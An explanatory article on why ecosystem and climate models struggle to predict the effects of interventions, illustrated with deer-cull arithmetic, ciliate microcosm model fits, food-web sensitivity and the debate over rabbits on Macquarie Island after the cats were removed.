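# Why ecological and climate models often fail to predict the effects of large interventions

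## What it takes to predict the effect of an intervention

Ecosystem models and climate models are sets of equations that describe how a natural system changes over time. An ecosystem model tracks quantities such as the number of cod in a sea or the amount of algae in a lake, while a climate model tracks the temperature, winds, moisture and currents of the atmosphere and ocean. Governments use both to decide how many predators to cull, how many fish a fleet may land or how fast to cut emissions, and researchers use them to study whether people could cool the planet by reducing the sunlight that reaches it. All of these uses depend on an intervention forecast, a prediction of what will happen if someone changes the system, compared with leaving it alone. Some of these forecasts have been accurate, and others have been badly wrong.

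### What the models are made of

Paniw, Cousens and colleagues (2023), in *Theory, prediction and application*, describe a model as one or more equations that relate variables to each other. An imaginary island that can feed 1,000 deer is enough to show the parts:

N (next year) = N + r × N × (1 − N/K) − C

N, the number of deer this year, is the state variable, which the model updates at every step. The parameters, or adjustable numbers, are K, the number of deer the island can feed (here 1,000), and r, the herd's yearly growth rate when food is plentiful. C, the number of deer that hunters shoot each year, is an outside influence, which the modeller supplies rather than calculates from the equation. Calibration means choosing r and K so that the model's output matches past counts.

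Models used in practice have many more parts. One of them, inSTREAM, was built to help divide a river's flow between people and trout. It simulates individual fish that choose when and where to feed, balancing growth against the risk of being eaten by a predator. Its representation of the trout's life cycle draws on about 150 published studies, according to *Empirical ecology to support mechanistic modelling* (Railsback, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025).

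The largest climate models divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and calculate how air, water and heat move between them. Many of the equations are laws of physics, which hold however the climate changes. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas that contain adjustable numbers. Ecologists have few equations as reliable as the laws of physics, so more of an ecosystem model depends on calibration or judgement.

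### Three different tasks

A model's easiest task is to forecast a system that nobody disturbs in a new way. A weather forecast, for example, starts from the measured state of the atmosphere and runs a few days ahead, assuming the conditions that produced recent data will persist.

A projection describes how the system would develop under assumed conditions, such as a given path of emissions. In the *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, a climate prediction is an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, while a projection depends on assumptions about society and technology that may or may not come true. Usage is looser elsewhere. On the World Bank's climate portal, for example, a projection becomes a prediction once someone labels it "most likely".

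Predicting the effect of an intervention takes two forecasts, one with the change and one without, and the effect is the difference between them. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes. After an intervention, they have to estimate the counterfactual, what would have happened without it, from a model or from a comparison such as an untouched lake nearby. If a model overestimates an island's deer population by 50 both with and without hunting, the error cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other. An error in how the herd responds to hunting does not cancel, and makes the predicted effect wrong. Planque (2015), in *Projecting the future state of marine ecosystems, “la grande illusion”?*, notes that managers have generally used Atlantis, a model of whole marine ecosystems, to compare the trade-offs between options rather than to predict the future state of the sea.

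Skill at forecasting an undisturbed system may be useless for predicting the effect of an intervention, as a household barometer shows. Low air pressure lowers the needle and also tends to bring rain, so someone who records the needle and the weather for ten years can forecast tomorrow's rain fairly well from the needle alone. Holding the needle up with a finger will not prevent rain, and it ruins the forecast because the needle no longer follows the pressure. Ten more years of records would not have helped predict either result, because nobody touched the needle during those years.

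The Canadian lynx and the snowshoe hare are a harder case. Records of furs sold to the Hudson's Bay Company between 1821 and 1934 show both animals rising and falling roughly every ten years. A model fitted to these records could plausibly forecast the next peak, but that would not establish whether shooting the lynx would end the hares' cycle. Lynx may cause the cycle by eating hares, or hares may cause it by overgrazing, with lynx numbers simply following. Paniw and colleagues point out that hares in some places go on cycling where lynx are rare or absent.

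Railsback and colleagues argue that fitting a model to a whole system's past behaviour means assuming, usually without saying so, that the underlying mechanisms will stay the same. They propose modelling the mechanisms instead, such as feeding, growth and predator avoidance, so that the response to new conditions follows from what individual animals do. They build such models themselves, so they have a stake in the argument. Planque is less hopeful, because modellers of mechanisms must still assume that the processes seen so far include the ones that will matter later. He gives the example of shell-building in sea creatures, which modellers ignored a few decades ago and which may become central as the ocean acidifies. The two positions are compatible, since modelling mechanisms helps when an intervention puts known processes under new conditions, but much less when it sets off a process that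 nobody has described.

Ecologists also disagree about whether successful prediction is evidence about causes. Some advocates of structural causal models, which begin with an explicit diagram of what affects what, have criticised using predictive models to infer causes. *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference* (2025) replies to them, defending the older practice of comparing a model's predictions with observations as a valid way to assess causation. It distinguishes this practice from prediction that isn't guided by a causal hypothesis. However, a correct prediction supports one causal hypothesis over another only if the two predict different things, and often their predictions differ only once somebody intervenes.

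### Where the errors come from

A forecast of an intervention's effects can go wrong because the model starts from the wrong state. Wardens may estimate a deer herd at 1,000 when it numbers 800, and fish are harder to count. In some systems, a small error in the starting state grows with each step until the forecast is no better than a guess among all the system's possible states. Mathematicians call this deterministic chaos, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, even with perfect equations.

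The adjustable numbers may be wrong too, and past data may contain no information about the one that matters. Suppose the island's herd has stood at 1,000 for thirty years and nobody has shot a deer. The growth term is then zero whatever the value of r, so the model fits the counts equally well with r = 0.5 or r = 0.3, and forecasts the undisturbed herd perfectly with either. Hunters then begin taking 100 deer every year, which is a press perturbation (a sustained change rather than a single shock). The herd settles at about 724 if r = 0.5 but dies out within about 25 years if r = 0.3. Models with different equations can likewise fit the same past data but predict different effects of the cull.

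A structural error is a wrong equation or a missing process in a model, and adjusting the model's parameters cannot fix it. The trout model InSTREAM once predicted that a population would go extinct because muddy water would make feeding too difficult. The real trout persisted, and Railsback and colleagues report that the mismatch led to the discovery of a different way of feeding that is critical in muddy water. Published error ranges seldom account for structural errors. Planque finds that they usually cover only uncertainty in the parameters, although other sources of uncertainty can matter more, so a narrow range is weak evidence that a forecast is reliable.

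A model with the right equations will still give the wrong answer if the forecaster enters the wrong size of disturbance. For example, hunters may take 150 deer when the plan allowed 100. Climate scientists usually measure the size of a disturbance as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that an outside influence causes, in watts per square metre. Added carbon dioxide causes a positive forcing, which warms the planet, while the reflective particles that a large volcanic eruption leaves in the upper atmosphere cause a negative one. Checking an old warming projection therefore requires comparing the forcing it assumed with the forcing that occurred.

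The remaining difficulty is internal variability, the fluctuation of natural systems without any outside change. El Niño, for example, warms the surface of the tropical Pacific for a year or so and raises the global average temperature. Such fluctuations can hide the effect of an intervention or be mistaken for one. The IPCC defines a change as detected only when internal variability alone would be unlikely to produce it, for example with a probability below 10%. Internal variability can therefore make a correct forecast of an average effect look wrong for several years, or make a poor forecast look right.

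Modellers estimate some of these errors with an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in one chosen respect. Runs of one model from different starting states show the spread due to internal variability. Runs with different values for the adjustable parameters show how much the calibration matters, and runs of several models also reflect differences between their equations. However, if every model lacks the same process, all the runs can agree and still be wrong. The IPCC relies on comparison with observations to find errors of that kind, but there are no observations yet for a new intervention.

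### Why a large push is harder to predict than a small one

The island also shows nonlinearity, which means that the effect is not proportional to the size of the intervention. With r = 0.5, a yearly cull of 100 leaves a steady herd of about 724, and a cull of 120 leaves 600. A cull of 130 eventually leaves no deer, because the herd can never add more than 125 in a year. A straight line through the first two results would give a herd of about 540 for that cull.

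Feedbacks are a common reason for such behaviour. A feedback is an effect of a change that either strengthens that change (positive feedback) or weakens it (negative feedback). When hunters shoot deer, the survivors have more to eat and raise more fawns, which makes up part of the loss. This is a negative feedback. Melting sea ice causes a positive feedback because it uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight than the ice did, and the extra heat melts more ice.

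A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state and does not return when the change that caused the shift is slightly reversed. Suppose the hunters take 130 deer a year until only 350 remain, then go back to 120, a cull the herd could once sustain. The 350 deer add only about 114 a year, so the herd still dies out. Cutting the cull to 110 would save it. Ecologists call this hysteresis, meaning that undoing a shift takes a larger reversal than the change that caused it. A record of culls below 100 contains no collapse, so a forecaster with only that record must calculate the threshold from the model's equations. A structural error in those equations that had no visible effect on predictions for small culls can then determine whether the model predicts a collapse.

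### How the cases were chosen

The following nine cases range from laboratory ecosystems to the circulation of the Atlantic. Each has a documented forecast and, where possible, a measured outcome. Two cases, deliberate cooling of the planet and a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, still lack that outcome, but they are included because their models can be partly tested, for example against volcanic eruptions.

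Cases picked in this way can show how a forecast fails or succeeds, but not how often. Surprising failures make better stories than quiet successes, and scientists and journalists report them more. The removal of rats, cats and other invasive mammals from islands gives some idea of the distortion. A few removals are well known because they harmed native wildlife, but *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains* (2016), by a 30-member team under the biologist Holly Jones, found harm to only seven native species. According to the conservation group Island Conservation, the same study found that 236 native species benefited on 181 islands. Jones's team warns that monitoring is sporadic and limited, and infers that the true gains are larger, though such monitoring could also miss harms. The figures also don't show whether anyone had forecast these outcomes.

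Audits of environmental impact statements, the documents in which developers predict a project's effects, come closer to a fair sample of forecasts. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* followed up 865 predictions from 28 British projects. Only 488 could be checked, and the auditors rated 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly so. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, an Australian review by R. C. Buckley examined 181 impact statements in 1991 and found the predictions less than 50% accurate. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a vague forecast is easy to mark as nearly right. Neither figure can serve as a success rate for island-wide culls or changes to the planet's energy balance, which disturb a system much more than most building projects do.

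## Laboratory ecosystems: models that fit the data and disagree about the intervention

An ecosystem model of a lake or a forest may fail because of poor data, since nobody can count every species there. Microcosms, which are small communities of living organisms in closed containers, largely avoid this problem because researchers can keep conditions constant and count all the species of interest every day. In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024) used 110 microcosms to test whether models that match past counts also clearly predict the effects of an intervention.

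The counts came from an earlier experiment by another team, which filmed samples every day for 19 days and estimated each species' abundance from the video. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues used the microcosms that held three to five species of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms that live in water. They left out any that contained one ciliate species that dwindled under all conditions.

### How the models work

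The team fitted Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists have used since the 1920s and which take their name from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. There is one equation for each species:

growth rate of species i = rᵢ + aᵢ₁n₁ + aᵢ₂n₂ + … + pᵢ

The growth rate is per individual, so 0.1 means the population is growing by about 10% per unit of time. The n's are the abundances of the species, and rᵢ is the rate at which species i would grow if it were rare and alone. Each interaction number, such as a₁₂, is the effect of one unit of species 2 on the growth rate of species 1. It is negative if species 2 eats species 1 or competes with it, and positive if species 1 benefits. The last term, pᵢ, is the intervention. For a permanent cull, it is zero before the cull starts and negative afterwards.

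A three-species model has 15 adjustable numbers: three starting abundances, three growth rates and nine interaction numbers. A five-species model has 35. The 19 days of data supply 57 counts for three species and 95 for five, which seems enough to determine the adjustable numbers.

To calibrate a model, a computer started from random parameter values and adjusted them until the gap between the model and the counts stopped shrinking. Different starting values led to different final values, many of which fitted about equally well, so the team kept the best 10% of the fits rather than only the best one. It continued until it had 500 models for each microcosm. All 500 followed the observed rise and fall of every species.

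### What the fitted models predicted

Lubiana Botelho and colleagues first tested the models on an undisturbed system, fitting them to the first 18 days and forecasting day 19. Many models came within 25% of the count for one or more species, but none of the best 50 for any microcosm did so for all its species. A "no change" forecast, which repeats the count from day 18, performed about as well as the models and had a slightly lower median error.

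The team then simulated interventions by applying a press perturbation to each of the 500 models, lowering the growth of one species after day 19. It ran each model for three more time steps with and without the press, and recorded whether the press raised or lowered each species' abundance. The team called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85% of the models gave the same direction. By that rule, 91% of the simulated interventions produced ambiguous predictions. In a representative five-species microcosm, the models consistently predicted that pressing a species would reduce that species, but gave conflicting directions for almost every other effect.

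The interventions were simulated, so the test measures how far the models agree with one another, not how accurately they predict real culls. Measuring accuracy would require researchers to cull one ciliate in some microcosms, leave matching microcosms alone and compare the two groups. The 91% is not an error rate, because the rule counts a prediction as ambiguous if 80% of the models predict an increase and 20% a decrease, even though the majority may be right. Still, a manager with 500 equally good models and no other information cannot tell which of their conflicting predictions to trust.

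The disagreement comes from the interaction numbers. The team classified each pair of species in each model as competitors, as predator and prey, or as mutualists, which benefit each other. Even with 19 days of good counts, the team could clearly identify one type of interaction for fewer than 1% of the pairs.

Models with similar parameter values did not always make similar predictions either. In one three-species microcosm, two models whose parameter values were closely correlated (0.9) gave clearly different forecasts for two of the species after only three time steps, while two others with very different values (a correlation of −0.25) gave similar forecasts. Modellers often test whether a conclusion holds by slightly varying each parameter of the best-fitting model, but this misses equally good fits with very different parameter values.

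### Why a small difference in one number can reverse the prediction

The long-term effect of a press perturbation follows from the Lotka-Volterra equations in a few steps. Suppose a community has settled, so that every growth rate is zero. Write r for the list of growth rates, n for the list of abundances and A for the interaction matrix, the table of all the interaction numbers. Then:

r + A n = 0

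Someone now changes the growth rates by p and keeps the change in place. If the community settles again with new abundances m, then:

r + p + A m = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves A (m − n) = −p, and therefore:

change in abundances = m − n = −A⁻¹ p

A⁻¹ is the inverse of A, the matrix that undoes multiplication by A. Its entries combine all the routes by which a change in one species reaches another, including those through other species. The result is exact for Lotka-Volterra equations as long as the community settles and no species dies out. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues, 2013) derives the same form for models with other equations, using the Jacobian, a matrix of how each population's growth responds to slight changes in each abundance. That version holds only for small perturbations. *Characterizing species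 interactions to understand press perturbations* (Novak, Yeakel and colleagues, 2016) compares several related matrices that ecologists use. In the following example, every abundance starts at 1, so A is also the Jacobian and we don't need to distinguish between these matrices.

A hypothetical predator eats two kinds of prey, which also compete with each other. An abundance of 1 might stand for a thousand animals.

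| Effect on the growth of | per unit of prey 1 | per unit of prey 2 | per unit of predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −c |
| Prey 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Predator | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The number c is the harm that the predator does to prey 1. Growth rates of 1.5 + c for prey 1, 2.1 for prey 2 and 0 for the predator keep every abundance at 1. A permanent cull then lowers the predator's growth rate by 0.5, and the formula gives these eventual changes:

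| Species | c = 0.25 | c = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Prey 1 | −4.9% | +4.9% |
| Prey 2 | +46.8% | +41.5% |
| Predator | −73.9% | −73.2% |

The cull therefore harms prey 1 if c is 0.25 and helps it if c is 0.35, although the predator eats prey 1 in both cases. Losing one unit of predator raises the growth of prey 1 by c directly. It also raises the growth of prey 2 by 0.6, and each extra unit of prey 2 lowers the growth of prey 1 by 0.5. The indirect harm is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so prey 1 gains only if c is larger than 0.3. The algebra confirms it. Combining the equations for the two prey gives:

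0.75 × change in prey 1 = (0.3 − c) × change in predator

The predator declines, so the change in prey 1 has the same sign as c − 0.3.

As with the undisturbed deer herd, a researcher could not tell from records made before the cull which value is right. Every abundance stays at 1 if c is 0.25 and the growth rate of prey 1 is 1.75, and also if c is 0.35 and the growth rate is 1.85. To tell the two models apart, the researcher would need data from a period when predator numbers changed, with counts precise enough to show how prey 1 responded. Abundances in the microcosms did change, but with up to 35 numbers to estimate, an error in one could still offset an error in another.

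The example also shows why the timing of a measurement matters. With c = 0.25, prey 1 first rises by about 3%, because the predators decline before prey 2 has time to multiply. It drops below its starting level only after about four time units (four years, if the rates are yearly). Someone who stopped counting after two years would report that the cull had helped. The microcosm models ran for only three steps after the press, so they too describe an early response that may differ from the long-term one.

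If a larger cull lowers the predator's growth rate by 1 instead of 0.5, the formula predicts an impossible decline of almost 150% in the predator population. In the full model, the predator dies out once the reduction reaches about 0.68. Reducing the growth rate further has no more long-term effect, and prey 1 settles about 7% below its starting level if c is 0.25, or about 7% above it if c is 0.35.

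### Larger food webs have more indirect routes

In 1988, the ecologist Peter Yodzis assigned a range of plausible interaction strengths to real food webs and calculated the inverse matrices. The direction of many long-term responses depended on which strengths he used, so a diagram of who eats whom was not enough to tell whether a species would increase or decline.

Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations*, measured how quickly prediction gets harder as food webs gain interactions. They assigned hypothetical interaction strengths to food webs, treated the resulting responses as the truth, and checked how often less precise versions of the same web predicted the right direction. At around 25 pairwise interactions, useful prediction already required very good estimates of the strengths. The supplement to their paper, *Calculating the weighted-predictions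 matrix of loop analysis* (2011), gives results for 17 real food webs when the forecaster knows only the sign of each interaction. Predictions were right 50% to 60% of the time, and in ten of the 17 webs they were no better than a coin toss.

Novak and colleagues found that even poor estimates of interaction strength give better predictions, on average, than the signs of the interactions alone. Measuring the strongest interactions precisely slowed the loss of predictive accuracy, while doing so for only the weakest ones made little difference. In a similar exercise with simulated food webs, Aufderheide and colleagues concluded that researchers should prioritize the death rates and feeding rates of long-lived top predators with varied diets.

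Aufderheide and colleagues also compared their method with a real event, the arrival of the peacock bass, a predatory fish, in Gatun Lake in Panama. Their model correctly predicted whether nine of the 12 groups of species in the food web would increase or decline, but the outcome was already known and the correct predictions mostly followed from simple reasoning: the fish that the bass ate declined, what those fish had eaten increased, and competing predators declined. The model also made two counterintuitive predictions, that black terns and a group of small fish (the sailfin molly and mosquito fish) would benefit, but both declined. The blackbelt cichlid unexpectedly increased, although the model had predicted a decrease. Aufderheide and colleagues think the likely cause is that they estimated the model's numbers from body size instead of measuring them in the lake.

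Besides opposing routes, an interaction matrix that is close to having no inverse also makes abundances extremely sensitive to a model's parameters, as *Spectral properties and phase diagrams of sparse antagonistic random matrices* (2026) describes. Suppose two competing species each start at an abundance of 1 and reduce their own growth by 1 per unit of abundance. If each also reduces the other's growth by 0.5 per unit, a permanent cut of 0.01 in one species' growth lowers its abundance by 1.3%. The same cut lowers it by about 10% if the competition is 0.95, and by about 50% if it is 0.99. A small error in measuring strong competition can therefore change the predicted effect several-fold.

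Some questions about a community need less precision. *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* reports that estimates within a factor of ten can predict fairly well whether a whole community will return to its previous state after a small shock, but not how individual species will respond. Iles and Novak's *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically-Constrained Food Webs* challenges the assumption that larger communities are always harder to predict, for food webs in which body size constrains the strength of the interactions. This constraint rules out some of the conflicting models. However, a manager who wants to know whether a cull will save a particular bird species needs to predict how that one species will respond, which is the hardest of these predictions to make.

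### Can an uncertain model still guide a choice?

To choose between culling and doing nothing, managers may only need to know which option leaves a threatened species better off, not how many animals there will be. Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020), in *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, tested this idea on 1,000 computer-generated ecosystems with two to nine species. They simulated 20 years of monitoring, fitted Lotka-Volterra models to the imperfect counts, removed one predator and compared the models' predictions with the ecosystem's true state ten years later.

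Individual forecasts were often very uncertain. The predicted difference between removal and no action was about as uncertain, although Adams and colleagues had expected it to be easier to predict because some errors should cancel. Many of the ecosystems were already stabilizing, so the no-action forecast was fairly easy. Most of the uncertainty came from the removal, which left little shared error to cancel.

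The direction of the effect was more predictable. The models correctly forecast whether a species would be better or worse off in more than 70% of cases, even with counts only every four years and measurement errors of 40%. Reducing the measurement error to 10% improved the forecasts more than counting every year did. The researchers concluded that managers needn't wait for models to become precise before using them.

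Whether 70% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a removal that helps a species scores 1 point and one that harms it loses 1 point. Acting whenever the model predicts a benefit, and being right 70% of the time, then gains 0.4 points on average. If a harmful removal loses 3 points, perhaps because the species could die out, the same policy loses 0.2 points on average. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) also gives examples in which more accurate forecasts do not lead to better decisions. Adams and colleagues compare their 70% with a coin toss, but a simple rule, such as "whatever the predator eats will increase", might also beat a coin.

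The microcosm results do not necessarily contradict this optimism, because the two studies measured different things. If 70% of the fitted models predict an increase, Adams and colleagues can count that as a prediction of an increase and check it against the true outcome, whereas Lubiana Botelho and colleagues would call it ambiguous. The majority prediction could therefore be right 70% of the time in the microcosms even if most predictions were ambiguous. Nobody knows whether it was right that often, because there were no real interventions to check it against.

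Better reasons for doubt come from how Adams and colleagues set up their test. They generated the data with the same kind of equation they then fitted to it, and the only randomness was measurement error. They also specified which species ate which, so the signs of the interactions did not have to be inferred from the counts. When they gave the models a wrong network, with every species linked to all those at other levels of the food chain, accuracy stayed above 65%, but they still specified which species were the predators. The microcosm models had no such information and could identify almost none of the interaction types. The case for using uncertain models is therefore strongest where field biologists have already worked out which species eat which, and weak where modellers hope to learn this from the counts alone.

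### When the equations are wrong

Better data on who eats whom would not help if Lotka-Volterra equations describe living communities poorly. Woodstock and Harris (2025) made this objection to the microcosm test in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*. In these simple equations, the amount of a prey species that a predator eats rises in direct proportion to the number of prey. Real predators get full and need time to handle what they catch, and prey hide. These factors moderate the species' effects on each other, and fisheries models generally include them. Woodstock and Harris also recommend calibration methods that penalise unnecessary complexity, and smaller models that contain only the species relevant to a decision. They point out that ecosystem models reviewed by independent experts already help set catch limits for forage fish along the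 US Atlantic coast. Passing a review is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, but it does show that careful users do not rely only on how well a model fits past data.

In their reply in *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes-Smith and colleagues (2025) narrow the original claim. They write that a single study cannot show how common the problem is, and that theirs did not show that all ecosystem models are unreliable. However, they had already tried a penalty for overfitting, a statistical method for choosing between models, a different measure of fit and a more nonlinear version of the equations, and none of these improved the results. They doubt that adding the missing feedbacks would solve the problem, because the extra terms would mean more numbers to estimate, but they accept that the equations may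 have been wrong for the ciliates.

The missing process may involve the ciliates' food, which for such organisms is often bacteria. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues describe the microcosms as fully observed, yet their equations cover only the ciliates and have no term for food. *Accuracy of the Lotka-Volterra model fails in strongly coupled microbial consumer-resource systems* (Mustri, Duan and Pawar, 2025) compared Lotka-Volterra equations with a more detailed model in which microbes compete for food and exchange chemicals. In strongly linked communities, the simpler equations significantly misrepresented whether the species could coexist and how they responded to disturbance. The study compared two models, so it does not establish what happened in the microcosms.

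A good fit would not have revealed such an error. Terry, Tabi and colleagues write in *Interaction Matrices as Unifying Tools for Navigating Ecological Complexity* that Lotka-Volterra equations can reproduce almost any pattern of population change, so a match with past counts is weak evidence that the interactions are right. They also note that a single number can be a poor description of one species' effect on another unless populations stay close to a fixed level. A large intervention moves them away from that level.

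Equations that look nearly identical can give different answers, a problem researchers call structural sensitivity. One way to measure it is to find the probability that two equations drawn at random from a set of very similar ones give different answers about whether a community is stable. *Modeling Cost-Associated Cooperation* (2025) applies this measure to a theoretical model, varying the curve that relates a predator's feeding rate to the amount of prey. When the permitted difference between curves increased from 0.05 to 0.1, stability depended on the choice of curve under more of the conditions examined. Field data on feeding rates are seldom precise enough to distinguish curves this similar.

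Models that governments use are sensitive in the same way. Dwyer, Holt and Lester (2025), in *Ensuring model assumptions support effective decision-making*, studied models of the Murray–Darling Basin, a large Australian river system where managers use thousands of flow targets to share water between farms and nature. Changing some modelling assumptions moved the predicted share of targets met from 30% to 80%, with the same climate and management. Simple default choices tended to give more optimistic results. The researchers advise managers to compare several models instead of averaging them into one prediction, which would hide their disagreement.

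Where there are no counts at all, predictions depend even more on assumptions. Modellers often keep only the parameter values that let all the species coexist in a stable balance. Vollert, Drovandi and Adams (2024), in *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling*, replaced this requirement with limits that local experts could supply, for example that a park had held between 200 and 600 dingoes over the past ten years. This changed the predicted populations and the expected response to management. Ecosystems that need an intervention have often been losing species or gaining invaders recently, so it is hard to justify assuming that they are in balance.

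Measuring interactions separately before making a forecast seems more promising than inferring them from a community's past. *Environmentally mediated interactions predict community assembly and invasion success* reports a test of this approach with gut bacteria. The researchers grew each species in liquid that another species had already used, to measure how much the other species helped or hindered its growth. They put these measurements into a Lotka-Volterra model and predicted the final share of each species in mixtures of two to four. The predictions for pairs were mostly good, and clearly better than predictions based on how each species grew alone. They failed mainly where one species could not grow at all in the other's used liquid, which made the interaction difficult to calculate. The mixtures were small, and the researchers predicted shares rather than the effect of a cull, but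 the model passed a test against living communities that had not been used to calibrate it.

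## Removing and restoring predators: Macquarie Island and Yellowstone

Outside the laboratory, people usually remove or restore a predator once, in one place, while other conditions are changing too. On Macquarie Island, an Australian nature reserve about halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica, the Tasmanian parks service killed the last feral cat in 2000, and within a few years rabbits had stripped much of the vegetation. In Yellowstone National Park, elk numbers fell steeply after wolves returned in 1995. Both cases are well-known examples of a trophic cascade, in which a change in predators affects their prey and then the plants the prey eat. Scientists still disagree about how much of the change in each place resulted from removing or restoring the predator.

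### A forecast with a condition attached

Cats had lived on Macquarie Island since about 1820, and sealers released rabbits there in the 1870s. The rabbits grazed down the tall tussock grass and the megaherbs, the large-leaved plants of the coastal slopes. In 1968, managers began releasing rabbit fleas, which spread the myxoma virus, and ten years later they introduced an effective strain of the virus. *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact* (Terauds, Doube and colleagues, 2014) estimates that rabbit numbers fell from about 355,000 in 1977 to between 20,000 and 30,000 in under ten years. The plants began to grow back.

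The cats mainly threatened seabirds, killing 60,000 a year by one estimate from the 1970s. The parks service decided in 1983 to eradicate them and began in earnest in 1985. While that work was under way, Brothers and Copson (1988) predicted in *Macquarie Island flora and fauna management* that if managers eradicated the cats and kept the rabbits under control, burrowing petrels would probably recolonise the island and the natural plant communities would return. They expected about half of the low herbfield to revert to tussock grassland. They also wrote that rabbit control would have to continue indefinitely, and that abandoning the work partway could cause greater ecological problems.

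They had already seen one indirect effect. Recorded sightings of wekas, flightless birds that people had brought to the island, fell from 326 in 1976 to 11 in 1984. Staff had shot some of the birds, but Brothers and Copson attributed most of the decline to cats, which ate more wekas as the virus reduced the number of rabbits.

The forecast for seabirds was largely correct. Grey petrels bred on the island in 2000 after an absence of more than 80 years, and other petrel species began to recolonise it. The forecast for plants was wrong for at least a decade. Rabbit numbers rose slowly in the late 1990s and then quickly, to about 222,000 in late 2005. According to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*, the ecologist Dana Bergstrom and her team estimated from satellite images that the vegetation had changed on nearly 40% of the island (roughly 5,100 hectares) by 2007, with moderate to severe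 change on almost 20% (roughly 2,600 hectares).

Rabbits were clearly responsible for the loss of the tall plants. Researchers had fenced rabbits out of small plots in many parts of the island, and a photograph from 2009 shows a megaherb dominating one of these plots but absent just outside it. Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The importance of integrating science and management*, concludes that the fenced plots leave no reasonable doubt. However, comparing the plots with the land around them cannot show why the island had so many rabbits.

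### Cats or virus?

In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) fitted statistical models to the rabbit counts and concluded that the increase "can be clearly ascribed" to the removal of the cats.

In *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues objected that virus control had faltered at almost the same time. No new stocks were available from early 1999 to late 2000. The manufacturer made a final batch in October 2000. It expired in April 2002, but staff kept using it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Bergstrom's models included the virus only as present or absent, so they could not account for this decline. Dowding and colleagues proposed that the rabbits increased because of some combination of less virus, no cats, plentiful food after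 20 years of plant recovery, and the weather. One member of the team, Keith Springer, worked for the parks service that had removed the cats.

They also pointed out that rabbits had established themselves on the island when cats were already there, and had reached very high numbers in the 1970s, when there were plenty of cats but no virus to control them. In the full record from 1974 to 2006, the virus and rainfall were the best predictors of rabbit numbers, and cats mattered statistically only when the researchers left the virus out of the model.

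In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied that cats in the 1870s had abundant seabirds to eat, whereas by 1997 they ate mainly rabbits. The team also refitted its models to the years 1991 to 2006, this time using the number of rabbits staff hit each year with virus-soaked pellets. After a drop in 2000, this number was generally as high as before or higher, but the team set it to almost zero from 2003 because the virus stock had expired. In the models, removing the cats accounted for about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits, depending on which population estimate the team used. The team described the effect of the virus as small.

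That description is misleading. In the model with the lower population estimate, the absence of cats adds 0.165 to the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers, which multiplies them by about 1.46. The virus term is −0.00034, but that is the effect of a single hit. About 485 hits would therefore cancel the effect of removing the cats, and 1,000 hits in a year, well within the scale of the team's chart, would cut rabbit numbers by about 54%. In the model with the higher estimate, the virus term is slightly larger but not statistically significant. The refitted models support the claim that cats mattered, but they don't show that the loss of the virus mattered little.

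The difficulty is clearer when the record is divided by whether cats were present and whether the virus was working:

| | Virus working | Virus absent or failing |
|---|---|---|
| Cats present | 1980s to mid-1990s: under 30,000 rabbits | 1977: about 355,000 rabbits |
| Cats gone | 2001–2006, in the original models of Bergstrom and colleagues | 2001–2006, according to Dowding and colleagues |

The two teams put the same years in different boxes, and whichever team is right, there are no data for the other box in the bottom row. Bergstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate how the two influences interact, because they had no data from a period with neither cats nor virus.

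The effects of cats and the myxoma virus on rabbits plausibly interacted. Rabbits with myxomatosis go blind but stay active, so cats may have caught many that would otherwise have recovered. In dry parts of Australia, predators can hold down a rabbit population that is already small but not one that has grown large. The virus may therefore have reduced Macquarie's rabbits enough for cats to control them, although Dowding and colleagues note that there is no evidence for or against this on the island. If it took both cats and the virus to keep rabbits scarce, the loss of either would have let their numbers grow, and the increase could not be divided into a percentage caused by each.

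The rabbit counts add to the uncertainty. Until 2004, staff counted rabbits through binoculars in eight small areas. They then added seven more, mostly on the coast, where rabbits seemed to be increasing fastest. In the original eight areas, numbers in 2005 and 2006 were about half those of 1978. Terauds and colleagues later found that a thermal camera detected more than twice as many rabbits as binoculars did, and they corrected the whole series to account for this. They did not try to determine the cause of the increase.

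Kirkpatrick calls the disagreement "unresolvable" but favours the virus explanation because the last vials expired in 2002 and, by his account, the last cat died in 2001. A one-year difference is weak evidence when rabbit numbers had been rising since the 1990s. A control site could have resolved the question, such as a similar island with the same weather and the same failing virus supply, where the cats stayed. Comparing rabbit numbers on the two islands would then have given an estimate of the effect of removing the cats. Without a second island, managers could have learned more by changing one thing at a time, for example by keeping the virus at full strength for several years after the last cat died, but they did not choose to lose the virus. Both teams agree that managers knew rabbits might increase but did not foresee by how much.

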